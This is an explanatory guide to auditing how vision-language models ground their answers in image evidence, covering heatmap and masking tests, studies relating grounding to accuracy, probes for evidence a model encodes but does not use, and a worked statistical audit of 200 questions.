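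The change to the image may have caused the result. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, found that hiding random pixels lowered a classifier's score faster than hiding the pixels Grad-CAM ranked highest. Hiding pixels chosen at random from within Grad-CAM's top group lowered the score faster still, so both the location and the scattered pattern of the hidden pixels mattered. Repeating a test with other fills, and with the same pattern elsewhere in the image, will usually reveal such an artefact. In the audit, no fill produced a positive correlation for attention, and CheXagent's effect on VinDr-CXR grew from 0.57 to 0.69 when blur replaced grey, so the grey fill is unlikely to explain either result.

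### Testing a measure where the evidence is known

None of these checks directly shows that a measure gives the right result, because nobody knows what an ordinary VLM used to reach its answer. Researchers have tried to solve this problem by building cases where they do know.

Wang and Wang used a linear classifier for handwritten digits. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the products are an exact explanation of its score. Wang and Wang then changed one weight for each digit so that the top left pixel, far from the writing, always made the largest contribution. Accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the explanation's pointing-game score fell from 100% to 0% because it correctly identified that pixel as the largest contributor.

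The example is a little unfair, because the corner raised every digit's score equally and so didn't affect which digit scored highest. A heatmap of the difference between the top two digits' scores would cancel out the corner's effect. For the glove question, this is a reason to explain the margin between the scores for "brown" and the next best colour instead of the score for "brown" alone.

A planted shortcut that does decide the answer makes a better test. The evaluator could train a copy of a VLM on photographs with a small sticker in one corner, whose shape always corresponds to the glove's colour, then confirm that swapping stickers changes the answer and recolouring the glove does not. Every measure of dependence should then identify the sticker. A heatmap that still peaks on the glove, or a box the model still draws there, is plausible but wrong. Passing this test would be weaker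 evidence than failing it, because a sticker is small and compact, while real shortcuts such as the general look of a baseball field are spread out.

The grid pointing game, which *Greedy PIG* (2023) takes from earlier work, is a simpler design that needs no training. Researchers stitch together images of different classes and check whether the heatmap for one class highlights that class's quadrant. For a VLM, the evaluator could combine four baseball photographs and ask about the glove in one of them. The other three are strong distractors. The evaluator knows where the evidence is, but the design can't guarantee that the model used it.

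Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, instead searched for real questions where the evidence was clear. They kept a question for a given model only if three things held:

1. The model answered correctly.
2. Its answer changed when an image editor removed the finding from the radiologist's box.
3. Its answer stayed the same when the editor changed the rest of the X-ray.

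MedGround-Bench has 3,940 samples across six VLMs. On the questions that needed only a direct answer, Xiong and colleagues converted heatmaps to boxes and measured their IoU with the radiologist's box. With a fixed threshold for what counted as hot, attention scored 14%, integrated gradients 13% and occlusion 20%. With the threshold tuned for each method and model, all three scored between 25% and 26%. In the same experiments, a method that marked almost the whole X-ray scored 28%. The heatmaps therefore did badly even where the region the radiologist marked was known to matter, and most of the difference between them came from the threshold.

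The paper's own method, MedFocus, reached 38%. It hides named anatomical parts, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart, and selects the part that lowers the answer's probability most when hidden. Part of its lead over the best existing method probably comes from using the same anatomical units as the annotators. MedFocus takes its list of regions from ImaGenome, one of the three sources of the questions, and its lead was 15 points on ImaGenome but only about 1 point on VinDr-CXR.

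The filter also kept only 2.3% of the questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 4.9% for a medical model built on it. A heatmap that fails on these clear cases is hard to trust elsewhere, but one that passes might still fail where the evidence is redundant or lies partly outside the box, because the filter removes those questions.

When the true evidence is unknown, an evaluator can at least check whether a measure is consistent. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) treats each image as a judge that ranks the heatmap methods, and tests whether the judges agree. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) gives the formula:

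$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. An $\alpha$ of 1 means that every image ranks the methods in the same order, and an $\alpha$ near 0 means that the rankings are effectively random. The 2019 paper found the existing faithfulness measures unreliable for the model it tested and advises against relying on a single measure. A high $\alpha$ is not enough to justify trusting a measure, since one that always favours large blobs would be perfectly consistent.

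### Whether to trust interventions over heatmaps

The argument for trusting an intervention over a heatmap is that the intervention directly tests what the answer depends on. A heatmap is an indirect calculation, and researchers check whether it is faithful by intervening. When the two disagree and the intervention had proper controls, researchers should usually trust the intervention.

But an intervention without those controls can be worse than a heatmap. Deletion, for example, scored random pixels above Grad-CAM. Interventions also test the model on an altered image, where it may rely on something it had not needed in the original. And an evaluator can change only the regions somebody thought of, while a heatmap covers the whole image and may point to a region nobody thought to test. Liu and colleagues found that deeper layers attend to the evidence even when the answer is wrong, and that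 highlighting those areas for the model improved its answers without further training. Attention maps can therefore contain useful information about location even if they are poor at ranking causes.

For the glove question, the combinations might be read as follows, provided the control mask and the control edit left the answer alone:

| Peak of the heatmap | Answer with the glove hidden | Answer with the glove recoloured black | Likely explanation |
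|---|---|---|---|
| On the glove | "Brown" | "Black" | The model uses the glove and guesses from its prior when it can't see it |
| On the glove | "Brown" | "Brown" | The model locates the glove but takes the colour from elsewhere |
| On the grass | "Can't tell" | "Black" | The model uses the glove, and the heatmap is wrong |
| On the grass | "Can't tell" | "Brown" | The model needs to see that there is a glove, then gives the usual colour |

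The last row is the easiest to misread. Masking alone would suggest that the answer was well grounded and that the heatmap was wrong. Only the recoloured photograph shows that the model never used the colour.

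## How grounding scores relate to accuracy

A model that reads the glove's colour from the photograph isn't necessarily right more often than one that always says "brown". Suppose a model's answers rest on the evidence for a share $g$ of the questions. If it gets a share $r$ of those right and a share $s$ of the others, its accuracy is

$$A = g\,r + (1-g)\,s$$

Raising $g$ improves accuracy only if $r$ is larger than $s$. Suppose 95 of 100 photographs show a brown glove, and a model that reads the small, distant glove is correct 80% of the time. If the model always answers "brown", it scores 95%. If it reads the glove in a random half of the photographs and answers "brown" in the rest, it scores 87.5%. If five colours appeared equally often, the same change would raise its score from 20% to 50%.

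Better grounding can therefore lower accuracy on one test and raise it on another, which explains much of the apparent contradiction between research findings.

### Training on the right regions and the wrong ones

Around 2019, researchers tried to make VQA models more accurate by training them to rely on the image regions that people considered relevant. They usually tested this on VQA-CPv2, a dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing, so a model that relies on the language prior tends to answer wrongly. Two methods, HINT and SCR, raised accuracy on it by 8 to 10 points. Both use gradients to estimate how sensitive an answer is to each region, and penalise the model when the answer is most sensitive to regions other than the relevant ones.

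Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. They inverted the human importance scores in one version, so that the model learned to depend on what people had ignored, and used random scores in another. They also tested each version on VQAv2, where the usual answers stay the same:

| Regions used in training | HINT, VQA-CPv2 | SCR, VQA-CPv2 | HINT, VQAv2 | SCR, VQAv2 |
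|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model, UpDn) | 40.1% | 40.1% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| Relevant | 48.2% | 49.1% | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% | 60.3% | 59.1% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% | 59.5% | 61.4% |

On VQA-CPv2, the choice of regions made no difference. Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra training helped because it weakened the model's tendency to give the usual answers. HINT's accuracy on the training questions fell from 84% to 74%, for example. They then dropped the regions and, on 1% of the training data, penalised the model for giving any answer a high score. The resulting model reached 48.9% accuracy.

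On VQAv2, where guessing the usual answer often works, every version did worse than the original model. HINT's accuracy fell least with the relevant regions, which might weakly suggest that relevance mattered, but SCR did about as well with random regions as with relevant ones.

Shrestha and colleagues also checked which region each correct answer was most sensitive to. For 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, that region was not among the three most relevant. The versions trained on the wrong regions did even worse on this measure but were just as accurate on VQA-CPv2. So by this measure, training on the relevant regions improved grounding without improving accuracy.

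The 70% and 80% figures may be unreliable because they depend on gradients. When Reich and colleagues compared ways of ranking objects by importance, Grad-CAM barely distinguished the questions that passed their masking test from those that failed. Some of the correct answers that Shrestha and colleagues count as poorly grounded may be well grounded but have misleading gradients.

### Plausible explanations that are also faithful

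Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, got a different result by training for more than agreement with human marks. Their method also teaches the model to answer correctly from the relevant objects alone, to be uncertain when it receives only irrelevant ones, and to give irrelevant objects little weight. They ran it with random regions too, as Shrestha and colleagues had recommended. The "shifted" tests below have a different mix of questions and answers from the training data:

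| Training of UpDn | CLEVR-XAI, ordinary | CLEVR-XAI, shifted | GQA, ordinary | GQA, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71.4% | 36.8% | 51.8% | 31.8% |
| VISFIS | 72.8% | 43.8% | 54.8% | 34.9% |
| VISFIS with random regions | 69.7% | 33.3% | 49.8% | 29.9% |

This time the right regions helped and random ones hurt, so the gain came from the human marks. The effect was smaller for LXMERT, a stronger model, which gained 0.5 points on the ordinary CLEVR-XAI test and 1.1 on the shifted one.

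But the gain didn't come from making the model's explanations more like people's. On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple shapes, the agreement between model and human importance scores fell from 28.8 to 22.7 (out of 100) with the full method. Across all versions of UpDn, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19.

Ying and colleagues found a relationship between plausibility and accuracy when they looked at individual questions and accounted for faithfulness. They sorted about 4 million predictions into three groups by how faithful the explanation was, as measured by sufficiency and comprehensiveness. In the most faithful group, accuracy rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible explanations to about 90% for the most plausible. In the least faithful group, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy.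 That makes sense because an unfaithful explanation doesn't show what the model relied on, even if it points to the right object. Ying and colleagues note that the trends need not be causal.

Ying and colleagues then tested whether grounding scores could predict which models would do well on the shifted CLEVR-XAI test. Accuracy on the ordinary test predicted this very well, with a correlation of 0.86 across about 100 versions of UpDn. The correlation was 0.33 for accuracy with only the relevant objects visible, 0.16 for stability when irrelevant objects changed, and 0.02 for uncertainty without the relevant objects. Adding all three scores to ordinary accuracy gave 0.85, so they didn't improve the prediction. The researchers still think these properties are reasonable to want in a model, but can't recommend them as predictors of how well it will generalise.

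These versions shared one architecture, which may have made ordinary accuracy an unusually good predictor. Two models of different kinds could have the same accuracy but rely on the prior to very different degrees.

### When the usual answers stop working

Reich and colleagues compared different kinds of model using FPVG, which tests whether a model's answer stays the same when only the relevant objects are visible and changes when only the irrelevant ones are. They conclude that neither FPVG nor accuracy indicates the other. Of their nine main models, OSCAR+ had the highest accuracy (70.5%) with an FPVG score of 26.4%, while VLR had the highest FPVG score (36.2%) with an accuracy of 57.3%. The correlation across the nine works out at about −0.27, which is too weak to mean much with so few models.

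Within a model, however, the questions that passed FPVG were more often right. Reich and colleagues give the ratio of correct to incorrect answers for each group on GQA-101k, a dataset with an ordinary and a shifted test. Converted to accuracy, the ratios are:

| Model | Ordinary, passed | Ordinary, failed | Shifted, passed | Shifted, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 57% | 53% | 44% | 30% |
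| UpDn trained with VISFIS | 58% | 55% | 46% | 32% |
| MMN | 66% | 53% | 55% | 36% |
| VLR | 66% | 52% | 68% | 51% |

For UpDn, the gap between the groups grew from about 5 points on the ordinary test to 13 on the shifted one. The groups that failed FPVG include many answers that came from the prior, and the shifted test makes the prior wrong more often. VLR uses fixed rules to retrieve its answers from the image and hardly uses the prior, so the shift made little difference to it.

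These rates roughly correspond to $r$ and $s$ in the formula, so we can use them to estimate how much of the gain from VISFIS could have come from better grounding. VISFIS training raised UpDn's FPVG score from 17.5% to 25.1% on the ordinary test and from 19.3% to 25.2% on the shifted one. If the accuracy of each group had stayed the same, moving that many questions from failing to passing would have added about 0.4 points of accuracy on the ordinary test and 0.8 on the shifted one. UpDn gained 1.9 and 2.6 points. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from higher accuracy within the groups, including on questions that still failed FPVG.

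A shifted test can still reward poorly grounded answers. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that models answered correctly but failed FPVG on 28–40% of the questions in four such tests. On GQA-OOD, one of the four, nearly two-thirds of UpDn's correct answers failed FPVG. Since FPVG also fails some well-grounded answers, poorly grounded correct answers are probably less common than these figures suggest.

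They then built a test that a model could hardly pass without the evidence. Their models receive a list of detected objects, each described by word vectors for its name, attributes and position. To make an edited question, Reich and Schultz changed the relevant object's description, for instance from a cat to a dog, and left the question alone. They also tried a training method called Infusion, which corrects the descriptions of relevant objects in the training data so that they always support the answer. The table shows each score before and after the switch to Infusion:

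| Model | FPVG, original questions | Accuracy, original questions | FPVG, edited questions | Accuracy, edited questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 34% → 43% | 40% → 42% | 27% → 66% | 16% → 64% |
| LXMERT | 31% → 41% | 42% → 42% | 19% → 57% | 14% → 59% |
| MMN | 40% → 44% | 43% → 44% | 27% → 58% | 21% → 60% |
| MAC | 32% → 43% | 40% → 41% | 22% → 64% | 16% → 64% |

The results on the original questions show most clearly why an accuracy benchmark can miss an improvement in grounding. LXMERT's FPVG score on these questions rose by 10 points but its accuracy hardly changed, while its accuracy on the edited questions more than quadrupled.

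FPVG and accuracy were almost certain to rise together on the edited questions, because a model can rarely answer "dog" correctly without using the edited description. Identifying a dog from a word vector is also much easier than recognising one in a photograph, so the size of the gain may not carry over to models that receive pixels.

### Whether errors gather among insensitive answers

A VLM's answers that depend more on the relevant image region can be more or less accurate than those that depend on it less, depending on the benchmark. Zhang tested this with his Visual Sensitivity Index, which measures how much a model's output probabilities change when he blurs that region. He compared the least sensitive fifth of each model's answers with the most sensitive fifth. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, the error rate was 10.5% in the least sensitive fifth and 0% in the most sensitive. On MMVP, it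 was 15% in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive.

The MMVP figures are not very reliable. Zhang had 268 usable answers from this model, so a fifth of them is about 54. The difference comes to five or six errors. He reports a p-value of 0.043 for the reversal, before correcting for multiple comparisons.

Across all six models, the fifth of answers least sensitive to the marked region had about 1.7 times the error rate of the most sensitive fifth on POPE, and about the same error rate on MMVP. But the models differed widely. Zhang also calculated the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer was less sensitive than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is chance. On POPE, this was 0.59 for Qwen3-VL-8B but 0.42 for both versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Over six models and three benchmarks, it was above 0.5 in 9 of 18 cases, so sensitivity to the marked region did not help find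 errors overall.

The best results came from MMStar, a set of multiple-choice questions, for which Zhang blurred the whole image. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the measure reached 0.85 on mathematics and 0.87 on science. These were the highest results among 36 combinations of model and subject, each based on fewer than 50 questions, so luck probably explains part of them. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 0.29 on mathematics, so its wrong answers tended to be more sensitive to the blurring than its correct ones.

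*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* tested three open-weight models by blurring the whole image in seven steps, until no outlines were visible, and checking which answers changed. On RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels, about half the answers stayed the same throughout, and 93.3% of those were correct. Accuracy over all the questions was 92.7% on the unblurred images, so the answers that changed must have been correct about 92% of the time before the blur. Answers that depended on visible detail were therefore about as accurate as those that didn't.

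The same was roughly true across twelve benchmarks, where the answers that survived were on average 0.3 to 3.1 points more accurate than each model's answers overall. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an insensitive answer is probably wrong or that a correct answer is sensitive.

### Easy questions, hard questions and reliable context

The relationship between grounding scores and accuracy depends partly on how much detail the question needs. "Is there a baseball glove?" is easy to answer from a blurred outline or from the baseball game around it. If nearly all such answers are right, the ones that rest on the glove can't be much more accurate than the others. The surrounding scene can even be more informative than the glove when the glove is only a few ambiguous brown pixels.

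On harder questions, a model has more ways to fail after finding the evidence. MMVP consists of pairs of images that CLIP, a common vision encoder, does not distinguish well. A model may depend on exactly the right region of these images and still misread it, which would produce an error with high sensitivity. Zhang similarly suggests that most of LLaVA-1.5-7B's errors in mathematics were failures of reasoning. Mini-o3's wrong answers to ViEBench's reasoning questions fit the same pattern, since its crops were well placed.

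Some of the apparent relationship on POPE may come from the boxes that Zhang's detector drew when the object was absent. If a model wrongly answers that a chair is present, its answer can look insensitive to the evidence even if another object caused the error.

### Attention on the evidence during wrong answers

The failures described so far could have happened because the model either missed the evidence or picked it up but didn't use it. Liu and colleagues looked for the second kind of failure in *Seeing but Not Believing* by comparing the average attention on visual tokens inside and outside boxes that people had drawn around the evidence.

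Their finding that the deeper layers favour the evidence even when the model answers wrongly shows that the evidence's location had some influence on where the model attended, but not that the model read the evidence correctly. A model can attend to the right line of a receipt and mistake a 3 for an 8, and its attention map would look the same if it had read the line correctly and then ignored it.

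Liu and colleagues therefore also tested the effect of changing the images. They used about 100 annotated examples to find the layers whose attention best matched the evidence. For each new image, they darkened the areas that received little attention in those layers and asked the question again. Across eight open-weight models, accuracy rose by an average of 5.7 points on four sets of questions, mostly about text in documents and photographs.

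The LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5 models used attention from Qwen2.5-VL, so their gains don't show that they had located the evidence themselves. The other four models used their own attention and gained 5.5 points on average, a net correction of 11% to 21% of their errors. For at least those errors, the attention map contained useful information that the model had not fully used. However, darkening the background may have helped the model read the text, in which case the original problem was that the model couldn't see the text well enough.

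### Evidence that a probe can find

A probe can test for content as well as location. *Encoded but Unused* asked LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B for the colour, material or shape of objects in photographs. The probe for these attributes works as follows:

1. Take the model's visual tokens for the part of the image that contains the object.
2. At each layer, convert each token into a ranking of the words in the model's vocabulary.
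3. Score how far the correct word, such as "red", ranks above its alternatives, such as "green" and "blue".
4. Feed the scores from all the layers into a small classifier, which decides whether the model has encoded that colour.

A second probe checks whether the model has encoded the object. If both probes give positive results and the model still answers wrongly, the error counts as a case where the model encoded the evidence but did not use it. By this measure, such cases made up 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

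The probes make mistakes, so the researchers also derived a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with the evidence encoded, $n$ the share on which the probes find nothing, and $q$ how often they find nothing when the evidence really is missing. The errors on which they find nothing include at least those with missing evidence that the probes correctly reject, so

$$n \ge (1-\mu)\,q, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \mu \ge 1 - \frac{n}{q}$$

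Nobody can observe $q$ directly, so the researchers estimated it by adding noise to the object and measuring how often the probes then found nothing. They assumed that the probes would reject missing evidence at least that often. For LLaVA, $n$ is 15.6% and the published bound is 77.5%, which implies a $q$ of about 69%. The bound isn't very sensitive to this assumption. If $q$ were only 40%, LLaVA's bound would still be 61%. For Qwen, the published bound is 61.0%.

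The rates may still be too high, for two reasons. First, LLaVA disagreed with the reference answer on 39% of these fairly simple questions, and some of its answers may have been acceptable. If a yellow and black car is labeled "yellow" and the model answers "black", the probe will correctly find yellow, and the researchers will wrongly count the model's answer as an error. Second, the attribute probe has an easier task than the model, because it receives the object's location and only has to check one proposed value.

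The researchers then increased the model's attention to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had detected the evidence and 12% of those where they hadn't. The difference supports the probes, since random labels would not have predicted which errors were easier to fix. But about three-quarters of the errors where the model supposedly had the evidence and didn't use it remained, so too little attention to the object can't have been the only cause.

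*Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* looked at altered pictures, such as an ostrich with three legs, for which models tend to give the usual count. Its probe read the count from the last token of the prompt, which can draw on both the image and the question. When the models gave the usual count, the probe gave the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 62.5% for the 7B version.

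This probe may also have relied on a shortcut. If altered birds in the training data usually have three legs, the probe could detect a bird and traces of an edit, then output "three" even if the model does not encode a leg count. Testing the probe on kinds of object and edit absent from its training data would help to rule this out.

The researchers also tested for a causal effect, but only in the 3B model. They ran the model on the image of the ordinary ostrich, replaced the last token's state at one layer with the state from the altered ostrich image, and measured how far the margin moved towards the true count. Replacements in the early layers had almost no effect. The average effect was 0.067 at layer 26, 0.223 at layer 27 and 0.301 at the output.

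A replacement at the output reproduces the model's response to the altered picture, so 0.301 is the whole effect of the extra leg. It multiplies the odds of the true count against the usual one by only about 1.35 ($e^{0.301}$). The third leg influenced the output, but far too weakly to change the answer in most cases. This supports "encoded but unused" better than the probe alone, because a probe shows only that the information can be extracted, not that the model used it.

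### How far this applies to the newest models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that are small or old. The studies from 2020 to 2024 used models that receive a list of detected objects. The largest model in the tests by Zhang and by Liu and colleagues has 32 billion parameters, and both probe studies used models with 7 billion or fewer. Attention and probe tests also require access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

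The relationship also seems weak in some newer closed models. Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna were only slightly more accurate on Layered-VQA when they cited exactly the right layers. However, this result relies on the layers the models reported, so it doesn't show whether answers that depend on the evidence are more accurate.

Comparisons based on one answer per question also include luck, which blurs any relationship with grounding. *EarthRecord* (2026), a benchmark about changes in satellite imagery, gave each model 226 questions three times. Its counts give these rates:

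| Model | Average accuracy of one pass | Right in all three passes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 89% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 41% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 19% |

Questions that the model got right every time accounted for 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's correct answers, but fewer than half of GPT-6 Luna's. An evaluator who runs Luna once will therefore mark many questions as correct that it would fail on another try, and a grounding score is unlikely to predict which ones. Consistency also varies by question type. When *EarthRecord* required all three passes to be right, the six leading models lost 6.8 points on mapping questions and 2.4 on questions computed from variables in the record.

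The evaluator can reduce this noise by running each question several times and comparing the question's grounding result with the share of its answers that are correct. But consistency can't be used to measure grounding, since a model that answers "brown" to every question about gloves will give the same answer every time.

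## A worked audit of one model on 200 questions

The results in this audit are invented, except those credited to a named work. An evaluator asks a VLM 200 short-answer questions, each about a different photograph. Most of the questions are similar to the one about the fielder's glove. The model gives an answer and a box, and the box is right if its IoU with the evidence region is at least 0.5. The evaluator then asks the questions again without the photographs. For the questions the model got right, the evaluator hides the evidence region in one run and a random region of the same size in another. Finally, the evaluator edits 60 of the photographs so that a different answer becomes correct.

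| Result | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer with the image | 160 of 200 | 80% | 74–85% |
| Right answer without the image | 90 of 200 | 45% | 38–52% |
| Right region | 120 of 200 | 60% | 53–67% |
| Right answer and right region | 104 of 200 | 52% | 45–59% |
| Correct answer changes with the evidence hidden | 88 of 160 | 55% | 47–63% |
| Correct answer changes with a random region hidden | 16 of 160 | 10% | 6–16% |
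| Both images in an edited pair right | 33 of 60 | 55% | 42–67% |

These are Wilson intervals. For a rate $\hat p$ measured on $n$ questions, with $z = 1.96$, the limits are

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

The more familiar formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, is unreliable for small samples. If a model gets 10 out of 10 counting questions right, this formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated evaluations with 100 questions and found that the formula's 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals.

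The intervals in the table describe how the model would do on similar questions. The 2026 *New Report* from NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes this from accuracy on the benchmark's own questions. The interval for that accuracy is narrower because the choice of questions adds no uncertainty.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If several questions shared a photograph, the intervals would be too narrow. The evaluator should then resample whole photographs with all their questions, as *Do Visual Grounding Decoders Need Feed-Forward Networks?* (2026) does.

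### Comparing 104 with 96

The model got both the answer and the region right on 104 questions, compared with about $200 \times 0.80 \times 0.60 = 96$ expected if the two were unrelated.

It is tempting to check whether 96 falls inside the interval for the 104. It does, since 45–59% of 200 is about 90 to 118 questions. But 96 isn't a fixed target, because it comes from the same sample's accuracy and region score. The full table gives a better test:

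| | Right region | Wrong region | Share with the right region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 104 | 56 | 65% |
| Wrong answer | 16 | 24 | 40% |

The model found the right region 25 percentage points more often when its answer was right than when it was wrong, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 40 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the eight extra questions.

The model may still not have used the region to answer. Suppose half the photographs show a large glove and half a small one. On the large gloves, the model gets all 100 answers and 80 regions right. On the small ones, it gets 60 answers and 40 regions right. Even if answers and regions are unrelated within each half, we would still expect both to be right on $80 + 24 = 104$ questions. The evaluator should therefore repeat the comparison separately for large and small evidence regions.

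### The net effect of masking

Hiding the evidence changed 55% of the correct answers and hiding a random region changed 10%, so the net effect is 45 percentage points, or about 72 of the 160 answers. Subtracting the random-region rate matters partly because the evaluator tested only correct answers, some of which were lucky and might have changed on any second run.

Both masks cover the same 160 questions, so the interval for the difference depends on how many answers changed under only one of them. If $b$ answers changed only with the evidence hidden and $c$ only with the random region hidden, then

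$$\text{net effect} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose 8 answers changed under both masks. Then $b = 80$ and $c = 8$, so the standard error is 4.7 points and the interval is 36 to 54 points. The sample is easily large enough to show that hiding the evidence has an effect of its own.

The size of that effect still depends on where the control mask goes. In their chest X-ray audit, Lotfinia and colleagues measured a net effect of 27.0 points for Gemma-4-26B when the control mask was in a far corner of the image, and 19.8 points when it was at an anatomically matched position, usually the same place on the other side of the chest.

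The same formula works for the blind baseline. The photograph raised accuracy by 35 points. If the model answered 10 questions correctly only without the photograph and 80 only with it, the interval is 27 to 43 points. The model answered another 80 correctly both times. It could have used its prior on those, so an unchanged answer under masking is hard to interpret.

### What 200 questions cannot settle

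Suppose a second model answers 168 of the same questions correctly, a lead of 4 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, which removes the variation caused by differences in question difficulty. If the second model is right on 18 questions that the first gets wrong, and wrong on 10 that the first gets right, the interval for its lead is −1 to 9 points, so the audit can't show which model is better. At that rate of disagreement, the evaluator would need about 700 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point lead.

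Published comparisons have the same problem. When *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of several models, a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A large enough test can detect small differences. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to direct its attention to the evidence and, using paired comparisons on 1,396 questions, measured a gain of 1.8 points over otherwise identical training, with an interval of 0.5 to 2.9.

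Running the model more times on each question can help when new questions are expensive to label. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that variation between a model's answers to the same question usually added more noise than the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces the noise from that variation.

With only 60 edited pairs, the 55% pair accuracy is too rough an estimate to show whether the model gets more than half of such pairs right. The pairs are also not a random sample of the 200 questions, because the evaluator could edit only photographs where one fact could change by itself. If the model was right on 80% of the 60 originals, as it was overall, it got about 48 right and followed the edit on 33 of those. The share of answers that changed under masking also happens to be 55%, but it measures something different, on different questions.

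All these intervals hold only if the grading is correct. Suppose another model judged the answers, and a person who regrades a random 50 finds that it accepted three wrong answers and rejected one right one. The judge agreed with the person 92% of the time but overstated accuracy by 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 76%. The interval also widens to roughly 9 points either way, because 50 answers give only a rough estimate of the judge's bias.

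This correction is a simple form of prediction-powered inference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends the method and warns against running significance tests on raw judge scores, even when agreement is high. A larger test narrows the interval around a biased score but does not remove the bias.

### Right region, but the answer survives masking

The totals don't show how regions and masking results combine on individual questions. Suppose the 160 correct answers divide like this:

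| | Answer changes with the evidence hidden | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Right region | 70 | 34 |
| Wrong region | 18 | 38 |

The 38 answers in the bottom right are the most likely to be ungrounded, since both tests gave evidence against grounding. The 34 above them and the 18 to their left need further checking.

For the 34, the evaluator should first show the masked photographs to people who haven't seen the originals. In the chest X-ray audit, two radiologists answered with the marked region hidden, judging from the rest of the X-ray where necessary. Hiding the region changed 38% of one radiologist's correct answers and 13% of the other's. The three VLMs that used the image were in between, at 21–28%. Many of those X-rays evidently had useful evidence outside the marked region.

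If people can still answer, the evaluator should look for a second copy of the evidence or an outline that gives it away, then enlarge the mask and try again. If they can't, the evaluator should recolour the glove to see whether the answer depended on it.

If the model still answers "brown" after the recolouring, and also answers "brown" without any photograph, this points to the prior. If it gives a different answer without the photograph, this suggests that "brown" came from something else in the photograph, such as the catcher's mitt, and the evaluator should recolour that next.

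### Wrong region, but masking changes the answer

Some of the 18 are probably not conflicts. The random mask changed 10% of the correct answers, so about 6 of the 56 answers with a wrong region might have changed under any mask. The evaluator can set aside questions where the random mask also changed the answer, or repeat the test with several random masks.

For the rest, the evaluator should draw the reported box and the evidence region on the photograph. The reported box may be on the glove but too large or too small to reach an IoU of 0.5. If all the boxes are off in the same direction, the cause is probably the coordinate conversion. The evidence region may also be wrong. When two radiologists rated 120 of the boxes used in the chest X-ray audit, one judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, and the other judged that 47 did.

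If both boxes look sound, the next test is to hide the region the model reported, with its own control mask. Suppose the model boxed the fielder's face. If hiding the face doesn't change the answer, the model used the glove but reported the wrong evidence. If hiding the face changes the answer too, the model may need the face to tell the fielder from the catcher, and the evidence label should include it as context.

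### Matching the tests to the purpose

Not every audit needs all these tests. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, advises evaluators to decide an evaluation's purpose first because it affects every later choice.

| Purpose | Tests needed | Result to judge by |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a model | Accuracy with and without the image, and edited pairs, with the same questions for every model | Paired differences between models |
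| Checking a training method | The same tests before and after training, a copy trained on the wrong regions, and fills and edits that the training didn't use | Gain over the wrong-region copy across several training runs |
| Approving a clinical use | Swaps or edits that reverse the finding, masks with controls, cases with and without the finding, and clinicians reading the same images | Results for each finding and type of scan |
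| Approving a document use | Value and box on the same field, edited values, and pages where another field could be mistaken for the right one | Share of fields with both value and box right |

Averages are especially risky for clinical use. Hiding the marked region changed 72% of Gemma-4-26B's correct answers on X-rays taken from back to front, but only 21% on those taken from front to back. Front-to-back X-rays are mostly taken with portable machines, often of sicker patients. The two groups also had different mixes of findings, so the view may not be the cause. Even so, anyone who approved the model based on the average would miss the difference.

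The evaluator should also choose the pass mark before seeing the results. Before they ran the opposite-answer swap, Lotfinia and colleagues set their rule for deciding which models used the image.

### What to report

To let others repeat the audit, the evaluator should state:

- Who or what marked the evidence regions, how well the annotators agreed, and what overlap counted as right.
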